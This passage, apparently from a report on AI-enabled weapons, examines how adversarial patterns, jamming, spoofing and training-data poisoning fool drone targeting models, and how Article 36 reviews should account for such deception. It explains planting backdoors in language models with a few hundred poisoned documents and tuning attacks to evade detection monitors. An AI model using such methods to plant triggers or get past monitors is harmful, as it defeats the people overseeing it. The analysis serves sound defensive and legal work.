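Linking systems can make an attack easier, as with the two drones that exchange scores. To get a score of 0.90 from a single drone with the simple classifier, an enemy must change each pixel by 0.032. With the two linked drones, a change of only 0.014 is enough, because it gets a score of 0.60 from each drone and the faulty exchange then raises the score to 0.90.

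A false input can also start a reaction that continues after the input has gone. In the earlier hypothetical example, two countries each set the size of their border patrols as a multiple of the other's. While neither has any drones in the air, both rules give zero and neither country launches any. If someone then feeds country A's radar ten false echoes for a few seconds, A launches nine real drones, country B responds with 13 or 14, and the two patrols keep escalating after the false echoes stop.

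The false echoes vanished in the first round, but this doesn't stop the escalation, because both sides are now counting real aircraft. Investigators examining the radar data from the fifth minute would find nothing wrong. The data attack started the process, and the interaction between the two countries' rules produced the escalation. Whoever sent the echoes needed to know roughly how the two sides respond to each other, but didn't need access to either side's software.

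People can pass on false inputs too. Danks worries less about direct attacks on a weapon's decision software than about false reports that distort commanders' understanding of events. To save memory and processing, software on a sensor may report only the objects it flags as unusual and discard the original images. Officers who suspect a mistake then have no image to check. Puscas warns that such malfunctions can quickly lead states to miscalculate and escalate.

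No enemy planned the false missile track in John Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. But an enemy able to create such a track deliberately could have relied on the battery's settings and procedures to turn it into a shootdown.

### Old and new deception

Armies have long deceived machines. In 1943 British bombers dropped strips of aluminium foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy landing craft (decoys), false radio traffic (a form of spoofing) and double agents to suggest that the main attack would come near Calais. A double agent resembles a poisoned training set, because the victim trusts the source and draws false conclusions from it.

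A printed pattern can fool a system just by producing the numbers the attacker wants, without having to look plausible to a person as a traditional ruse does. Danks observes that no ordinary deception would lead an intelligence officer to mistake a turtle for a rifle.

An enemy with a copy of the drone's model can also test thousands of patterns in private and use the model's gradient to improve each one. Allied planners had no comparable way to test their story before presenting it to the German high command. The enemy can then reuse a successful pattern, because a model with frozen parameters gives the same output for the same image every time, whereas a human analyst might grow suspicious after the third odd-looking launcher.

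Many attackers may not use this mathematics at all. NIST cites a study of a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages by analysing their images. The people who evaded it had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the images instead of calculating the best change. Soldiers can do much the same with mud, nets and smoke, so a team that tests the drone only against computer-designed patterns could miss the tricks it is most likely to meet.

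## Whether data attacks work in the field and defences hold

Researchers have often fooled image classifiers, but mostly on a computer or at close range. Far fewer have tried it against moving cars or flying drones. Most of the evidence from war concerns attacks on radio signals, not on trained models.

### Turtles, road signs and a cardboard box

The attack with the 3D-printed turtle worked under easy conditions. Athalye and colleagues had the classifier's full parameters, and they took 100 still photographs of an object small enough to hold. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs as a rifle and two as a turtle.

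Researchers have also tested attacks from moving cars. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier they had trained misidentified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in about 85 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar test in which a car approached a stationary pedestrian at about 7 km/h from 20 metres away. Software detected the pedestrian with over 90 per cent confidence behind a blank sheet of A4 paper, but failed completely when the sheet carried a printed pattern.

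Commercial products are harder to attack because attackers usually cannot inspect their inner workings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a cruder attack in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph.

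These successes don't carry over well from one product to another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks against a range of commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed in every frame as the vehicle approaches. If an attack has an independent 95 per cent chance of working in each frame, it will work in thirty consecutive frames only 21 per cent of the time.

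The hypothetical launcher drone has the opposite weakness. Its launcher score must stay high for two seconds, so an enemy can protect a real launcher by briefly lowering the score every second or so.

In the best-known military trial, described in Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), US Marines evaded a detection system without doing any calculation. Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent several days training the system on Marines walking about, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. This is an anecdote about one prototype, whose training data presumably included no somersaulting, but it shows how quickly people can find a gap in training data when asked to.

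### Attacks on aerial, infrared and radar images

Aircraft cameras photograph their targets from farther away, so a printed pattern looks smaller and less distinct. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) studied patterns meant to hide cars from a detector, software that finds objects in an image and gives each a confidence score. The attacker had full access to the detector. One pattern was a poster for the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and the other was a set of 3.2-metre strips to lay on the ground around the car.

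In tests on a computer, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the roof poster. Outdoors, the poster worked better. In a street filmed from about 40 metres up, it cut confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, while the strips cut it by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas the poster moves with it. The poster's results were uneven when filmed from a drone at about 60 metres, with cuts of between 25 and 79 per cent.

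A poster that lowers a detector's confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the threshold for reporting it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a car normally scores 0.95. A poster that cuts the score by 80 per cent brings it down to 0.19, so the detector misses the car. If the poster cuts it by only 25 per cent, the car scores 0.71 and is still reported.

The outdoor tests used only three cars and one old detector. Woo and Lee credit the outdoor results to an earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so those results are not new evidence about current systems. All these patterns were designed to hide a vehicle, so a reviewer can learn little from them about whether an enemy could make a bus look like a launcher from the air.

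In the computer tests, the detector scored 56 on a standard measure of accuracy when the images were unaltered. A roof poster with a random pattern reduced the score to 20, and one with a carefully computed pattern reduced it to 6. Most of the drop therefore came from covering the roof with something odd, which any soldier could do with a painted sheet. This result deserves more attention than Woo and Lee give it.

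Whether simulating weather helps the attacker also depends on the measure. Patterns designed with simulated rain, snow and fog reduced detection confidence less than patterns designed without them in every comparison, but reduced detection accuracy slightly more in every layout tested. The paper concludes from the confidence results that simulating weather does not help the attacker.

Infrared cameras record heat, so ink alone is not much use against them. According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), early attackers used light bulbs and heating films, which need a power supply. Later ones used hot and cold patches, but existing methods still do not fully produce patterns that both work on many different targets and survive bending. Heat also spreads, which blurs sharp edges. *AdvDyn* (2026) tries to avoid this blurring with a six-by-four panel of 24 tiles whose emissivity changes electrically.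 Emissivity is the heat a surface radiates as a fraction of the maximum possible at its temperature. A tile with an emissivity of 0.9 would be twice as bright as one at the same temperature with an emissivity of 0.45. If each tile had two settings, the panel could show 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) patterns, and an enemy could change the pattern as a drone approached.

*SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attack that uses metal corner reflectors to fool software that recognises targets in synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. The reflectors measure 30 centimetres along an edge and are placed around the target, with at least four needed to cover every direction. A reflector with triangular sides has a radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, of 4πa⁴/3λ², where a is the edge length and λ is the radar wavelength.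 At a wavelength of three centimetres, each reflector's cross-section is about 38 square metres, the same as that of a metal ball seven metres across. The physics is well established, but the simulation cannot show how much a badly placed reflector or cluttered ground would weaken the effect on the recognition software.

### A printed umbrella against commercial drones

The strongest of these tests used drones that anyone can buy. Some camera drones follow a person by keeping them the same size in the picture. An object looks twice as tall at half the distance, so if the tracking software locks on to something half the person's height, the drone flies closer until it has halved the distance. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that cause this mistake. In their most refined version, the software locks on to a smaller and smaller part of the pattern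 as the drone gets closer.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the tracking model, that version brought the drone within half a metre every time, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, rather than flying it, until the tracked box returned to its original size. This tested the tracking software properly but left out wind and the flight controls.

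Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. In six flights, they drew the DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, and in three they drew it to within 6 metres, but it never crashed. Two lighter drones, which follow at only about two metres, crashed in six and eight of their ten flights. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these products, and it happened to look a little like a standing person.

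Six successes in ten flights are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Still, the experiment shows that an attack developed on one tracking model can work on a flying product that uses a different one.

The implications for weapons are less clear. A drone that homes in on a target marked by an operator also needs tracking software, so it could have a similar weakness. But an attack drone is supposed to hit its target, so pulling it closer would not save anyone. The person under the umbrella would need a pattern that made the drone lose the target or aim at something else.

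### Jamming, spoofing and decoys in current wars

The evidence for signal attacks is much firmer. In 2024 the Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell. Under Russian jamming, the shells' hit rate fell below 10 per cent within months, and Ukraine stopped using them. Internal assessments can be wrong, but they deserve more trust than a public boast about an enemy's weapon.

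Published figures are harder to interpret. After a raid in November 2024, Ukraine's air force said it had shot down 76 of 188 Russian drones and lost track of about half, probably because of electronic warfare. Jamming may have brought some of them down, and false satellite signals may have led others off course. Some were probably unarmed decoys that would have crashed anyway. In Israel the same year, satellite spoofing made phones in Tel Aviv show their location as Beirut. This shows that spoofing affected phones, but not how many hostile drones it diverted.

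Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that their wooden decoys of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones spotted the decoys and passed on their positions, so the decoys probably deceived people rather than a classifier.

The closest thing to a wartime attack on image recognition is Russia's laying of old tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to identify an aircraft, TWZ reported. There is no public evidence that the tyres saved a bomber.

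Reports about AI-assisted drones mostly describe the drones' equipment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Lancet, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, reportedly includes AI-based targeting. A 2025 CSIS report estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial and does not cover mistakes. Makers' demonstrations need similar caution. Popular Science describes one from 2020 in which a sensor company's executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles, but the accompanying video showed a tree and a person walking in a car park marked as identical targets.

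None of these cases involves a pattern computed to fool a weapon's model. DARPA writes in its undated outline of *SABER*, a current research programme, that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". That could change without the public knowing, because an army that found a working pattern would keep it secret, and an army whose drone hit the wrong vehicle might never learn why.

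### How few poisoned documents are enough

The evidence on poisoned training data comes from laboratory experiments, but these are now much larger than before. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute of whether poisoned documents have less effect in a larger training set. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

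Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers found the same pattern when they retrained existing models on smaller datasets. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

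The result undermines the idea that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, but it does not show that 250 altered photographs would corrupt a weapon. The backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the safety training that developers normally give a language model later. More training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The trigger was also text, which reaches a language model exactly as the attacker typed it, whereas a camera would have to detect a yellow square on a bus roof despite distance, dirt and changing light.

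The finding applies more directly to decision aids that use language models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list one such aid, Defense Llama, which developers have demonstrated for command and targeting work. DARPA (2025) has told prospective contractors that SABER will focus on discriminative models, which sort inputs into categories, and will exclude language models.

Developers can defend against poisoning by recording the provenance of their data, meaning where each image came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. A digital signature can reveal later tampering, but developers also need to inspect the images themselves, because a signature cannot show that an image was already poisoned when someone collected it.

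Small collections are much easier to inspect than large ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 labelled images are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one poisoned image. A careful person would notice a bus labelled "launcher", but might miss a subtler alteration to an image with a correct label. Checking even 1 per cent of the text used to train the largest model in the poisoning study would mean reading the equivalent of about 1.5 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones.

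Using a small collection of training data may not protect a military model from the problem, because developers often start with a model already trained on public data. Woo and Lee's detector was trained on a large public set of everyday photographs and then on overhead images of cars. A provenance check that covered only the car images would miss a fault from the everyday photographs.

### What the defences can do

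Against evasion, the most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model throughout training and teach it the correct answers. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as two nested problems:

minimise over w the average of [the maximum over δ of L(w, x + δ, y)]

The inner problem is the attack described earlier, which finds the most damaging change δ to an image. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters w to reduce the loss on the attacked images. If each attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as long.

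Defences have improved measurably but remain incomplete. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported one of the best results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their model, trained to resist such attacks, labelled about 94 per cent of clean images correctly, and about 74 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels. Without this training, accuracy under a strong attack of this kind falls close to zero. A tarpaulin is not bound by the eight-level limit, so 74 per cent accuracy is not guaranteed against it.

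A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer. Suppose software cuts an image into 25 vertical strips, labels each one separately, and takes the most common label as its answer. It labels nineteen strips "bus" and six "launcher". A printed patch that touches no more than five strips can change at most five labels, so "bus" still wins by at least 14 to 11, whatever the patch's pattern. But a patch that touched seven strips could change seven labels, and "launcher" would win by 13 to 12.

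Other defences look for a suspicious area and cover it up before the detector sees the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of these and two certified defences, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. It measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the people in an image with fewer false detections. Patches designed to hide people reduced the average across eleven detectors to 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to 77, but it scored only 56 on its worst combination.

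Certified defences did less well than NutNet in a narrower test with a single patch. One detector scored 32 without a defence, 69 with the certified defence ObjectSeeker and 87 with NutNet. An army might still prefer a lower-scoring defence that comes with a proof of robustness, but the proof requires knowing in advance how many patches the enemy will use and how big they will be. The computation required also rises steeply with each extra patch.

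Some defences are too slow to use. PAD scored almost as well as NutNet but took about 30 seconds per image, and the launcher drone, at 50 metres a second, would fly 1.5 kilometres in that time. PAD did worse with printed patches in real scenes, where it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture, which on a weapon would be worse than having no defence.

When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, the attack weakened with distance, and the undefended detector's score rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at nine metres. A larger pattern could presumably work from farther away, so the nine-metre limit applies to these patches rather than to the method.

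### Attackers who adapt

Defences often do well in a fixed test because the attacks in it were designed before the defence existed. A real attacker can treat the defence as one more thing to fool. If a drone raises an alarm when an image looks suspicious, the attacker searches for a pattern that minimises

(attack loss) + λ × (alarm score)

where a low attack loss means that the pattern works, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding the alarm. The same gradient search then solves both problems at once.

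Xie and colleagues adapted their attack to evade PercepGuard, which monitors how the tracked box moves and raises an alarm if it does not move like a pedestrian. PercepGuard caught 61 per cent of attacks that used the original umbrella patterns, but only 3 per cent of the adapted attacks. The adapted attack was roughly as effective as the original.

They also adapted the pattern to evade a check that compares the tracker with a second detector and with the person's posture. The check's alarm rate fell from 89 to 52 per cent. It also raised an alarm for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas, and an operator who got that many false alarms on a rainy day would probably turn the check off.

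A high score against a known attack is weak evidence that a defence will hold. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) shows that its attack defeats existing defences, then proposes a detector built specifically to stop that attack. The detector scores up to 99 per cent on a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. A reviewer should ask how well the detector works after an attacker has had a few weeks to study it.

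In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient hard to compute, which slowed the usual search for errors without removing them. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attackers struggled against defences that look for something the attack needs, such as unusually strong activity inside the network. An attacker who suppresses that activity also weakens the attack. Randomness helped too, because an attacker cannot tune a pattern to a process that changes each time. Complex defences such as PAD were relatively robust, but mainly because their gradients are hard to use. The experience of 2018 suggests that this protection may not last.

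Training a defence on more varied attacks can also help, though not reliably. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences and tested them on types of patch that were not in the new training set. Against one such type, the first defence's score rose from 4 to 71, the second's from 52 to 73, and the third's only from 18 to 22.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It announced one of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), in 2019 to find defences that would work against broad classes of attack. GARD's most lasting results are tools for testing, including a shared platform for comparing defences, a library of attacks, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Zheng and colleagues compared their own, much larger set of images with APRICOT's 1,011. These tools make it easier to expose a weak defence, but GARD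 has not produced a general guarantee of robustness.

DARPA intends the successor programme, SABER, to create a permanent team that can attack AI-enabled ground and air systems under realistic conditions. The team would choose systems that forces could deploy within one to three years. DARPA argues that earlier tests took place in "relatively pristine" conditions and that the risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". According to AFCEA, four months of planning are followed by nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles.

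SABER's work has begun on a modest budget. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. These announcements describe plans, so officials approving a weapon will have no public figure for how often a computed attack succeeds against a fielded military system until SABER's teams report their findings.

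### The case for worrying about jammers first

A sceptic can make a good case for spending nearly all of a test team's time on jamming, decoys, smoke and mud. Jamming has ruined the accuracy of a weapon in war, while computed patterns have pulled small camera drones a few metres off their intended distance. Jamming also requires no knowledge of the weapon's model and does not depend on the light. Even in Woo and Lee's computer tests, a random poster produced most of the effect.

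This seems right as a guide to priorities today, but it is weaker as a prediction, because jamming changes the weapons that armies build. Both sides in Ukraine have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and drones that recognise their own targets. A drone that needs neither a radio link nor satellites gives a jammer little to attack, so its camera and model become the obvious places to look for a weakness.

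The sceptic's comparison also understates the risk of unintended engagements because it counts lost drones. A jammed drone usually misses or crashes, whereas a successful computed pattern could make it attack a bus chosen by the enemy. Spoofing and decoys can also redirect attacks, and a count of lost drones would understate that danger too.

The expense of designing an adversarial pattern may not protect an army for long, because once the design exists, each printed copy costs little more than the cloth. Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that such attacks are unlikely in everyday life because they take effort to construct, but that this offers little reassurance in war, where the enemy has the time and ability to make them.

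An enemy can also combine the two kinds of attack. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in a statement from DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could do this "to cause real harm on the battlefield". For example, an enemy could jam the radio link so that no operator sees the video, and use smoke so that the system has only one camera's view of a painted sheet. Even a crude pattern on the sheet might then be enough to fool the system.

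## What the law requires a review to foresee, and when it must be repeated

A lawyer reviewing the hypothetical launcher-hunting drone has to decide which failures count against it. Hardly any guided weapon would pass if she counted every trick an enemy might play, but if she ignored them all, she could approve a drone that anyone could use a printed pattern to steer towards a bus. The treaty rule on weapon reviews mentions neither deception nor emergent effects, so her decision depends largely on what a state should expect to happen when its forces use the weapon.

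### Article 36 and the states it binds

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by other international law that binds the state. A means of warfare is equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as targeting software. A method is the general way in which forces use their weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as an example of a method. On that reading, a state party must review the practice of sending out launcher drones in pairs that share scores, even if its lawyers have already approved the drone on its own.

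More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct the weapons reviews required by its Article 36. This gap weakens the claim that Article 36 has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) says the duty arguably applies to every state, because a state that must not use unlawful weapons has to check whether its weapons are lawful. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan thinks the Geneva Conventions' duty to "ensure respect" for the law of war obliges every state to review a weapon before fielding it but, unlike Article 36, does not require review during study and development.

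Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. The ICRC recommends that lawyers start at the design stage, look again during development and finish before the state signs a production contract. They should have the power to order tests, and they should consider how reliable the targeting mechanism is and whether the weapon's owner can limit its foreseeable effects in time and space. A state that buys a weapon must review it itself and cannot rely on the seller's assurances. An army that buys the launcher drone with its classifier already trained therefore has a legal reason to ask where the training images came from.

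According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, reviewers judge a weapon by its "normal or expected use". They don't have to analyse every possible misuse, since forces could misuse almost any weapon. A rifle can pass review even though a soldier could shoot prisoners with it. The ICRC adds that a weapon's legality depends on both its design and how forces will probably use it on the battlefield.

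### How the United States reviews weapons

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, says that American reviews predate the Protocol and rest on Pentagon directives. One directive requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and another requires an authorised lawyer to conduct it. The Pentagon also requires reviews of autonomous weapons to address all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Buchan notes that the United States treats these reviews as "policy". The Pentagon could therefore relax its procedures without amending a treaty, but it would still have to follow the rules against unlawful attacks.

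The department's *Law of War Manual* gives reviewers three questions:

1. Is the weapon designed to cause unnecessary suffering?
2. Is it inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it fall into a prohibited category, such as poison?

A launcher drone with an ordinary explosive warhead passes the first and third tests. The patterned tarpaulin and the two-drone loop are relevant to the second. If a weapon passes all three, the lawyers consider how forces plan to use it and can recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

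According to Buchan, American reviews cover weapons and weapon systems but not methods of warfare more generally. The U.S. Department of Defense likewise told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that its policy did not specifically require reviews of new methods. An American lawyer might therefore never be asked for a separate review of the plan to fly launcher drones in pairs. She could still examine the plan by treating the shared software as part of the weapon system or as a modification of it.

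### Whether expected use includes an enemy's tricks

One answer is that a review judges the weapon as designed. The test in the American manual is whether a weapon is *inherently* indiscriminate, and a drone that finds launchers reliably until someone deceives it does not seem to be. The legal scholar Kwik (2024) notes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that deception in war is usually lawful. Nobody concludes that a bomb was an unlawful weapon because an enemy misdirected it. If one successful deception made a weapon unlawful, either side could deprive the other of a weapon by finding a way to deceive it. A reviewer also cannot know what deceptions an enemy will invent.

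The opposing argument is that states build weapons to use against enemies, and enemies will try to deceive those weapons. The exemption for misuse most naturally covers abuse by the weapon's own users, but an officer who launches the drone over a patterned tarpaulin is using it as her army planned. Kwik argues that an attacker must account for the enemy's foreseeable actions and reduce the risk to civilians accordingly. He cites the military lawyer William Boothby, who reads the Protocol as requiring states to keep such systems robust against "known cyber interference" that would make their use indiscriminate.

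"Known" could refer to a kind of interference or to one particular trick. Civil courts faced with a similar question require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The judges accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but they held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents, arguing that the agents' unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and cannot excuse whoever deploys them. These cases are only an analogy for weapons reviews, because they decide who pays compensation and do not interpret Article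 36.

Still, the argument from known kinds of failure fits Article 36 better, since expected use on a battlefield includes an enemy. American reviewers would find it especially hard to call spoofing unexpected, because the Department of Defense requires weapons that use AI to resist it. The argument from design is right, more narrowly, that one successful trick does not prove a weapon inherently unlawful. Kwik thinks the state that deploys a weapon answers only for manipulation it could foresee and identify, and he applies that limit to weapon reviews. States keep most reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell which argument reviewers follow in practice.

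### The drone under each argument

The two-drone loop should count against the drone on either view. The army wrote the software that exchanges scores, plans to fly the drones in pairs, and expects them to meet farm lorries. Flying in pairs is the normal use, so a reviewer can ask for a trial of the pair without knowing anything about the enemy. For the hypothetical border patrols that react to each other, she could reasonably ask for a cap on the number of drones, but hardly for a forecast of the escalation.

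The two arguments give different results for the tarpaulin. If only the design matters, the drone passes, because its camera and classifier work as specified. If known kinds of failure matter, the reviewer has to ask what patterns the testers tried, since researchers have published such attacks for years. Suppose an enemy finds a working pattern a year after the review. The review was still sound when the lawyer signed it if a competent team had searched for six weeks and found nothing, but not if nobody had searched.

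Kwik would judge a case involving a backdoor by how carefully the state handled its data. A state that recklessly approves a model trained on images from unsafe sources may breach its duty to review. If the state took every reasonable step and a sophisticated enemy still planted a backdoor, it could have reviewed the weapon in good faith. A clean record in trials does not show whether the state took this care, so a reviewer would need to see how the developers collected and checked the images.

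### Unpredictability and indiscriminate weapons

The Protocol bans as indiscriminate any weapon that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. In both cases, the weapon must be "of a nature" to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. The Protocol sets no maximum error rate, and an occasional mistake does not make a weapon indiscriminate.

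An error rate that is acceptable in one place may be unacceptable in another. Suppose the drone recognises 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes one other vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. Over a stretch of desert with ten launchers and 100 lorries, it should give about nine correct alarms and 0.1 false ones, so roughly 1 per cent of its alarms are false. Over a town with one launcher and 5,000 other vehicles, it should give 0.9 correct alarms and five false ones, so about 85 per cent are false. In the town, the drone's owner could hardly claim to be directing it at a specific military objective. Article 36 allows for this difference because it requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", and a reviewer could approve the drone for the desert only.

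Unpredictability matters legally because it can leave the reviewer without these figures. Buchan attributes unpredictability partly to training data that don't match the battlefield, evasion attacks and systems that keep learning in use. He adds that when nobody can explain a neural network's answers, its good test results may owe more to luck than to judgement. He says the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only, stable surroundings or direct human control throughout. If no condition is adequate, the state cannot field the weapon.

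Some of these conditions protect better against accidents than against enemies. For example, a quiet stretch of countryside counts as a stable environment, but an enemy can change that by bringing in a tarpaulin printed with a pattern that deceives the system.

### The commander's duty on the day

The Protocol also requires precautions in each attack. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders normally apply these rules case by case, but the ICRC says reviewers should consider them too, as far as they can foresee a weapon's effects. This matters more for the launcher drone than for a rifle, because the drone's classifier does part of the verification and the commander cannot check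 its classifications after launch.

In Kwik's view, a commander may trust a favourable review but must stay alert to signs that the weapon is compromised or that the enemy is targeting it. Suppose a drone hits a bus covered by a patterned tarpaulin on Monday, and investigators find the cloth on Wednesday. Even if the pattern was unforeseeable on Monday, a commander who sends another drone over the same town on Friday, with nobody checking its targets, could not easily claim to have taken all feasible precautions, because the pattern was known by then.

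### What the enemy owes civilians

The people who lay out the tarpaulin also have duties. In the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Kwik examines when a deceptive pattern counts as an "attack", which in law means an act of violence. A painted sheet is not itself violent, but Kwik considers whether it has violent effects, as lawyers have come to do with computer operations. In his view, whether the pattern counts as an attack depends mainly on what the deceiver intends or can foresee.

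| The deceiver's aim | Example with the launcher drone | Does Kwik count it as an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the drone's own side | A pattern that makes the army's fuel lorries score as launchers | Yes |
| Harm civilians | A patterned tarpaulin on a full bus, to cause an atrocity | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste the drone's munitions on anything else | Patterned sheets scattered around a district | If the deceiver could reasonably foresee harm |
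| Hide the deceiver's own forces | A pattern that lowers a real launcher's score | Generally no, though a broader reading of "attack" could include it |
| Make the drone less accurate in general | Poisoned training images that cause random errors | If the deceiver could reasonably foresee harm |

If the deception is an attack, the deceiver has an attacker's duties. Soldiers who want the drone to strike the army's fuel lorries must check that the lorries are lawful targets, weigh the expected harm to nearby civilians against the military advantage, and take feasible steps to reduce that harm, such as showing the pattern only when the road is empty. Otherwise, they don't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but they must still take constant care to spare civilians, so they could not use a pattern that would obviously send the drone into a crowded street.

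The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a statement of the law by a group of experts, makes a person who interferes with a weapon responsible for its violence if he chooses its targets, or intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If he foresees indiscriminate strikes but does not intend them, the manual appears to leave the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner. Kwik would give those duties to the deceiver in that case too, because even a careful owner often cannot detect the deception before the weapon fires.

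Timing also affects whether interfering with a drone counts as an attack. Kwik thinks poisoning training images months ahead is less likely to count as one, because the person doing it usually can't tell where the army will use the drone or who will be nearby. A person who shows the drone the trigger for a backdoor chooses the moment and place, so this is much more likely to count as an attack.

Perfidy includes pretending to have protected status to betray an enemy's trust. If a pattern makes the software classify a soldier as a Red Cross worker, Kwik doubts that this is perfidy, because software has no trust to betray. He finds the case for perfidy stronger when a human operator sees the label and calls off the strike. He also doubts that a pattern that makes the drone detect a crowd of nonexistent civilians is human shielding, since it puts no real civilian in danger. Parking launchers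 beside a clinic to deter attack endangers real patients, and the law forbids using civilians as shields.

No treaty deals specifically with such patterns, so Kwik's scheme remains a scholar's proposal. It would be hard to enforce, because investigators would have to prove what the deceiver knew, and an enemy without access to the drone may not know what score a pattern produces. In any case, a reviewer should not count the enemy's duties as a safeguard. Under the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, and the drone's owner must keep monitoring it and making it harder to deceive.

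### How long an approval lasts

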